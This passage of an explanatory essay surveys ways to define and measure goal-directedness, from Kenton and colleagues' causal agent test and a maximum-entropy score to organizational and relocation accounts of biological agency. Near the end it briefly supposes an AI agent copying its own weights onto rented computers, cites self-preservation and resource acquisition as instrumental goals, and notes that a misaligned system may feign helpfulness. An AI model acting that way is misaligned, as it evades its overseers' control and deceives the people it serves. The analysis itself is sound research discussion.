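A richer set of devices causes the opposite problem. If a device can be any computer program, it can be a program that plans toward a goal. Describing an agent as a device then lengthens the description by at most the length of the planning program, however long the behaviour continues. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing programs that take long to run. They also accept that the result is subjective, since it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

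### If actions had different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock might happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider. They propose that an agent is a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently.

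Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. Cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10% of the time. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it steps left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose that the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time. Stepping right then gives

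0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30,

so a mouse that has learned about the ice should step left. If it does, it passes the test.

A thermostat alone does not count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' criterion, because it would not adapt if its actions had different effects. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on in a cold room. But engineers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same about most networks trained by reinforcement learning. The frozen network does not adapt, but the training process would have produced a different network if actions had different effects.

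This causal test resembles Dickinson's requirement that an action be sensitive to its causal link with the outcome, but it is more lenient because it allows the mouse to adapt through repeated trials on the new ice. An agent with one cached value for each direction would also switch direction after enough slips, without predicting where any step leads. The test therefore detects sensitivity to consequences somewhere in the system or its history, which reactive control can also have.

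It also requires deciding what counts as the policy. The recurrent network adapts to new slot machines while its weights stay frozen. Its policy changes with the machines if "policy" means the way it plays once it has settled, but never changes if "policy" means the whole mapping from past results to choices.

*Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022), a forum post about the paper, accepts that whether something counts as a decision depends on the choice of variables. In a comment on the post, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex has a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution. He suggested reserving the term "proper agents" for systems that can adapt by themselves. This distinction is useful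 because it separates a rat that stops pressing a useless lever from a moth that keeps flying to lamps, which counts as an agent only if its evolution is included.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The causal test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree, and returned to Dennett's idea that a goal should help predict behaviour. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, takes three steps:

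1. Choose the decisions to study and a utility function that expresses the suspected goal.
2. For each level of success that is possible, find the policy that achieves it while being otherwise as random as possible. This avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does.
3. Take whichever of these policies best predicts the system's actual choices, and calculate how much better it predicts them than pure chance does.

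With two options, one better than the other, suppose that a mouse picks the better one with probability p. The best prediction also gives that option probability p, so the score is

p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2.

For a mouse that chooses correctly 90% of the time, this is

0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303) + 0.693 ≈ 0.37.

The score is in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, one that is right 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that is always right scores the maximum of ln 2, or 0.69.

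The score measures evidence, and scores for separate decisions add up. Ten choices at 90% accuracy score 3.7 nats, which typically makes the goal hypothesis about 40 times as likely as chance. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37 nats per choice, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such behaviour a negative score instead.

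Their experiment with a simulated cliff shows that the measure can give a higher score to a goal that nobody specified. An agent crosses a grid to a goal region while a wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. The researchers computed the best possible policy for goal regions of different sizes. As the region grew from one square to four, the score for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since a larger target is easier to hit by accident. They also used a small neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves, and the score for that function stayed between 32 and 36. The best policy always went to the nearest squares of the region, so a narrower goal described it better than the goal it optimized.

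The choice of variables has an even larger effect. If the observer allows goals about a system's own actions, a deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that it would not be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes.

The score also depends on the situations a system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying a network's algorithm could avoid these problems, although in 2024 they considered behavioural measures more practical.

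### Separating effort from ability

A system can also fail at a task because it lacks the skill. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) argue that success is better evidence of capability than of goal-directedness. They define a model's goal-directedness by how far it uses its capabilities, so they estimate those capabilities separately and calculate how well the model would do if it used them fully.

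Everitt and colleagues count a language model as fully goal-directed on a task if it uses its full ability to do it. Suppose a model takes a correct measurement 90% of the time when that is its only task, and a larger task requires five correct measurements in a row. A model using its full ability would succeed in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of attempts, so one that succeeds in only 30% has more ability than it is using. Most of the language models they tested were not fully goal-directed in this sense.

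This definition gives a better measure than raw success, which would rate a weak but persistent system below a strong but careless one. But combining skills may itself be a skill, so the definition could count a lack of ability as a lack of goal-directedness. For example, a model that measures less accurately in the middle of a long task may be losing track of the task. A high score also doesn't show how the model chooses its actions, since a well-trained habit can use all of a system's abilities.

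### The black-hole collector

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of its examples target the maximum-entropy measure. In one, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none, so no strategy is better than any other, and the measure can't distinguish a determined search from random wandering. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves. The measure then can't distinguish a mouse that is trying to reach the black hole from one that moves at random.

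Rajcic and Søgaard say that the result for the black hole depends on how one formalizes the example, because the mouse's choices do change its path. But under MacDermott and colleagues' definition, the score is 0 if every policy has the same expected utility, because the most random policy that achieves that utility chooses actions purely at random. The path affects the score only if the observer also considers goals about the path.

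Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that when all behaviours score 0, all of them are equally goal-directed, which makes the measure too permissive. A score of 0 more naturally means no evidence of a goal, but the measure is then too strict, because the knight searching for a nonexistent Grail also scores 0 despite having a goal.

Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or only the protein in it. It might want the cheese now, or want to claim it for later. If a list of conditions describes a goal, one can always add another condition and ask whether the system has the more specific goal instead. An experiment can distinguish two such goals, but there are always more to distinguish. In the cliff experiment, for example, the measure favoured a smaller goal region over the real one.

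Other agents make it even harder to attribute goals. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it. It may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and its rival's best move depends on which is true. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations needed to model such mutual guessing grow exponentially. This limits what researchers can compute, but they concede that failing to measure something is not evidence of its absence.

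### Reading goals from the inside

Looking inside the system might avoid these ambiguities. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) define goal-directedness as the ratio between how likely a policy is under a way of generating policies that favours goals and how likely it is under one that favours them less. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, they also trained classifiers on the activations of models that had learned from either sparse or dense training signals, taking sparseness as a sign of goal-directedness.

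Rajcic and Søgaard object that such a classifier assumes goals can be recognized from a model's internals. Two systems could pursue cheese through very different internal mechanisms, and even one system could contain several algorithms for it. To test the assumption, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. They then used a second classifier to predict from each network's weights which task it had learned, and it did no better than chance.

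This experiment is weak evidence about goals. The networks only sorted points into groups, so they had nothing to pursue. The classifier was also given raw weights, whereas most successful studies involve reading and editing activations. Swapping two hidden units and their connections doesn't change what a network computes, so similar networks can have weights that look unrelated.

The objection counts more against a universal goal detector, trained on some networks and applied to others, than against a detailed study of one network, such as researchers' study of the Sokoban player.

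### Do people project goals onto nature?

Okasha, starting from biology, asks whether "goal-directed" picks out a real category and gives three reasons for doubt. Biologists outside neuroscience and psychology seldom use the term. The examples of goal-directedness have little in common, since understanding how a tadpole becomes a frog doesn't help explain how a salmon finds its home stream. Psychologists have also found that people tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none.

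The examples might therefore belong together only because of how people react to them. A firefly's mating display and an immune system's production of T cells both look like the work of something aiming at a result, or of a designer who aimed at one. Okasha would accept this explanation if the processes don't have an inner representation of the goal in common.

Even if Okasha is right about the category, it does not follow that every attribution of a goal is a projection. "Jade" names two different minerals that people grouped together because they look alike, but it is still a fact which of the two a given stone contains. Similarly, "goal-directed" could cover several different mechanisms, and a researcher could still discover which of them a particular animal has. Okasha thinks that some animals probably act from inner representations.

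He also shows that whether an as-if description works can depend on facts about the system. Evolutionary biologists often treat an organism as a rational agent, but this works only if the organism's traits serve the same end. The liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp its jaws to the tip, where a sheep may eat it and the fluke can complete its life cycle. A biologist who looked for the ant's own purpose in climbing would be misled. The agent description usually works because organisms have in fact evolved ways to suppress such conflicts.

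### Systems that keep themselves going

Organizational accounts base goals on what a living thing must do to stay alive. Its processes maintain the structures that keep those processes running. For example, a cell changes the mix of fats in its membrane when the membrane becomes too stiff or too loose, and it could not do this without an intact membrane. The cell would fall apart if it stopped making these adjustments, so some outcomes are good or bad for the cell itself, however an observer describes it.

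The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio developed a well-known version of the view that having a goal is a fact about a system. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, quote Moreno's view that a system is autonomous if it "actively maintains its identity". Moreno distinguishes the processes that build and maintain an organism from those that manage its dealings with its surroundings, and counts only the second kind as agency. On his account, a bacterium's swimming is agency because it helps to feed the metabolism it depends on. Rosslenbroich and colleagues also count the cell's internal upkeep as agency.

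Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde published a related account in 2009 that includes a requirement they call interactional asymmetry. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) compares this requirement to the everyday idea that an agent does something.

On these accounts, a bacterium has goals even though it compares no alternatives. A thermostat has no goals of its own, because holding the room at 20 degrees does nothing to keep the thermostat in existence. Neither does the target-seeking torpedo that Rosenblueth and colleagues credited with a purpose, since it destroys itself when it succeeds.

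### The relocation test

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a test for which biological systems could have goals. A system is a candidate if it could be removed, put back at a random place in its normal environment, and still maintain itself and reproduce there, at least for a time. If it survives only in a specific position as part of something larger, any goal belongs to the larger system.

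| Moved at random | What would happen | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| A human gene, within the cell nucleus | The cell would generally not copy it, because it lacks a site where copying can start | No |
| An autonomous retrotransposon, within the cell | It could still copy itself, because it encodes the enzymes it needs | Yes |
| A cell, within the body or in water | Single-celled organisms and many body cells would survive, but a long motor neuron would not | Often |
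| An organ, within the body | It would die unless a surgeon reconnected it | No |

A retrotransposon is a stretch of DNA that can insert copies of itself elsewhere in the genome. Some lack the enzymes needed for this and depend on those made by other retrotransposons, so they pass the test only where those enzymes are present. The result therefore depends on what counts as the normal environment, a choice that Bourrat and Barron admit is partly arbitrary. They use the test only to identify candidates and leave open whether a candidate really has goals.

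They treat the usefulness of goal talk in explanations as a separate question. The heart fails the relocation test, yet "the heart is for pumping blood" is a useful summary of a mechanism that would take a book to describe. Biologists also gain insight by treating a gene as if it were trying to copy itself. But goal talk can mislead. The belief that worker bees exist to serve their queen hid how much the workers collectively control her.

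This distinction resolves some of the disagreement between Dennett and his critics. Explaining a system in terms of goals can be useful even if the system has none, so the usefulness of the explanation alone doesn't show that the system has a goal.

### How a trained network fares

Bourrat and Barron restrict their test to biology, but it can also be applied to a trained network. A file of weights at a random place on a disk does nothing. It needs software that can load it, a computer with enough memory, electricity, and people who want to run it. Like a gene, it may exist in many copies, but other machinery has to make them.

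The result could change with the system and its surroundings. A model's weights alone would still fail, but an AI agent that could rent computers, copy its own weights onto them and start the copies would resemble an autonomous retrotransposon, at least in an environment with data centres and an internet connection.

Failing the self-maintenance test doesn't show whether a network is an optimizer, because neither search nor a represented objective depends on self-maintenance. A conventional chess program searches millions of positions but cannot maintain itself, while a bacterium maintains itself very well without searching.

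A defender of organizational accounts could answer that the chess program's objective belongs to its programmers, because winning and losing make no difference to the program. That may be right about whose goal it is, but a system that searches effectively for ways to achieve a harmful result is dangerous whether or not the result makes any difference to it.

Self-maintenance may also result from having an objective. Kenton and colleagues list self-preservation and acquiring resources among the goals that a competent agent may adopt as means to other ends. A network that planned to keep itself running for such a reason would begin to act like a living thing, but its objective would explain its self-maintenance, not the other way round.

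### The algorithm as a fact

Whether to call something a "goal" may be partly a matter of choice, but which algorithm a network runs is a fact, and neither the intentional stance nor the sceptics' arguments rule this out. For example, AlphaGo's policy network and the full program with tree search can both be described as wanting to win, but only the full program searches, whatever stance an observer takes.

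One objection to this reply is that describing something as running an algorithm is also a choice. If we can assign any meaning to any physical state, we can interpret the changing states of a bucket of water as the steps of a chess program. But such an interpretation makes no correct predictions about what would happen if someone disturbed the water.

A good description of a network specifies in advance what each part represents and predicts the effects of changing that part. The account of how the Sokoban network chooses between routes did this, and its predictions were correct. Even someone who doesn't call the network an optimizer should expect the same experimental results.

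The descriptions can still differ in level and accuracy. The Sokoban network can be described as multiplying and adding numbers or as extending and pruning paths. Both descriptions are true, but the second is only approximate, since edits based on it sometimes fail. "This network runs a search" can therefore be a fact that holds to a degree, like "this road is straight".

Knowing a system's algorithm settles some questions about its goals that observing its behaviour cannot. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect its target only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high on their measure of goal-directedness for the intermediate state as for the target. An agent that can earn money only by pleasing customers will therefore score at least as high for pleasing them as for earning money. Arghal and colleagues describe the same problem in AI safety, where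 a system with a misaligned objective may be helpful only because helpfulness serves that objective.

If the agent chooses actions by searching over predicted outcomes, a researcher could edit it so that it no longer predicts that pleased customers will pay. An agent whose goal is money should then stop trying to please customers, while one whose goal is to please them should continue.

Granularity causes more trouble when researchers try to name the objective. Suppose they find the component that scores outcomes in the maze agent trained with red doors. They can test whether it responds to doors or to redness, but the component may respond to anything red, upright and taller than it is wide. There is a fact about how it would respond to every possible input, and a complete list of those responses would predict what the agent pursues. There is no further fact about whether "door", "red thing"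 or some longer phrase is the right name. Since nobody can check every input, a name that fits all the tests may still fail to predict how the component responds to a new object.

What a system can be said to seek also depends on its surroundings. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Examining its brain would reveal a search for yellow. Whether that search leads to cheese depends on both the mouse and where it lives, and it would no longer do so reliably if there were also a lemon nearby.

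Granularity causes the most trouble when no single component does the scoring. The Sokoban network's tendency to take short routes can be described as part of its objective or as a side effect of how it searches. Both descriptions fit the same weights and predict the same moves, so measuring the network further would not decide between them.
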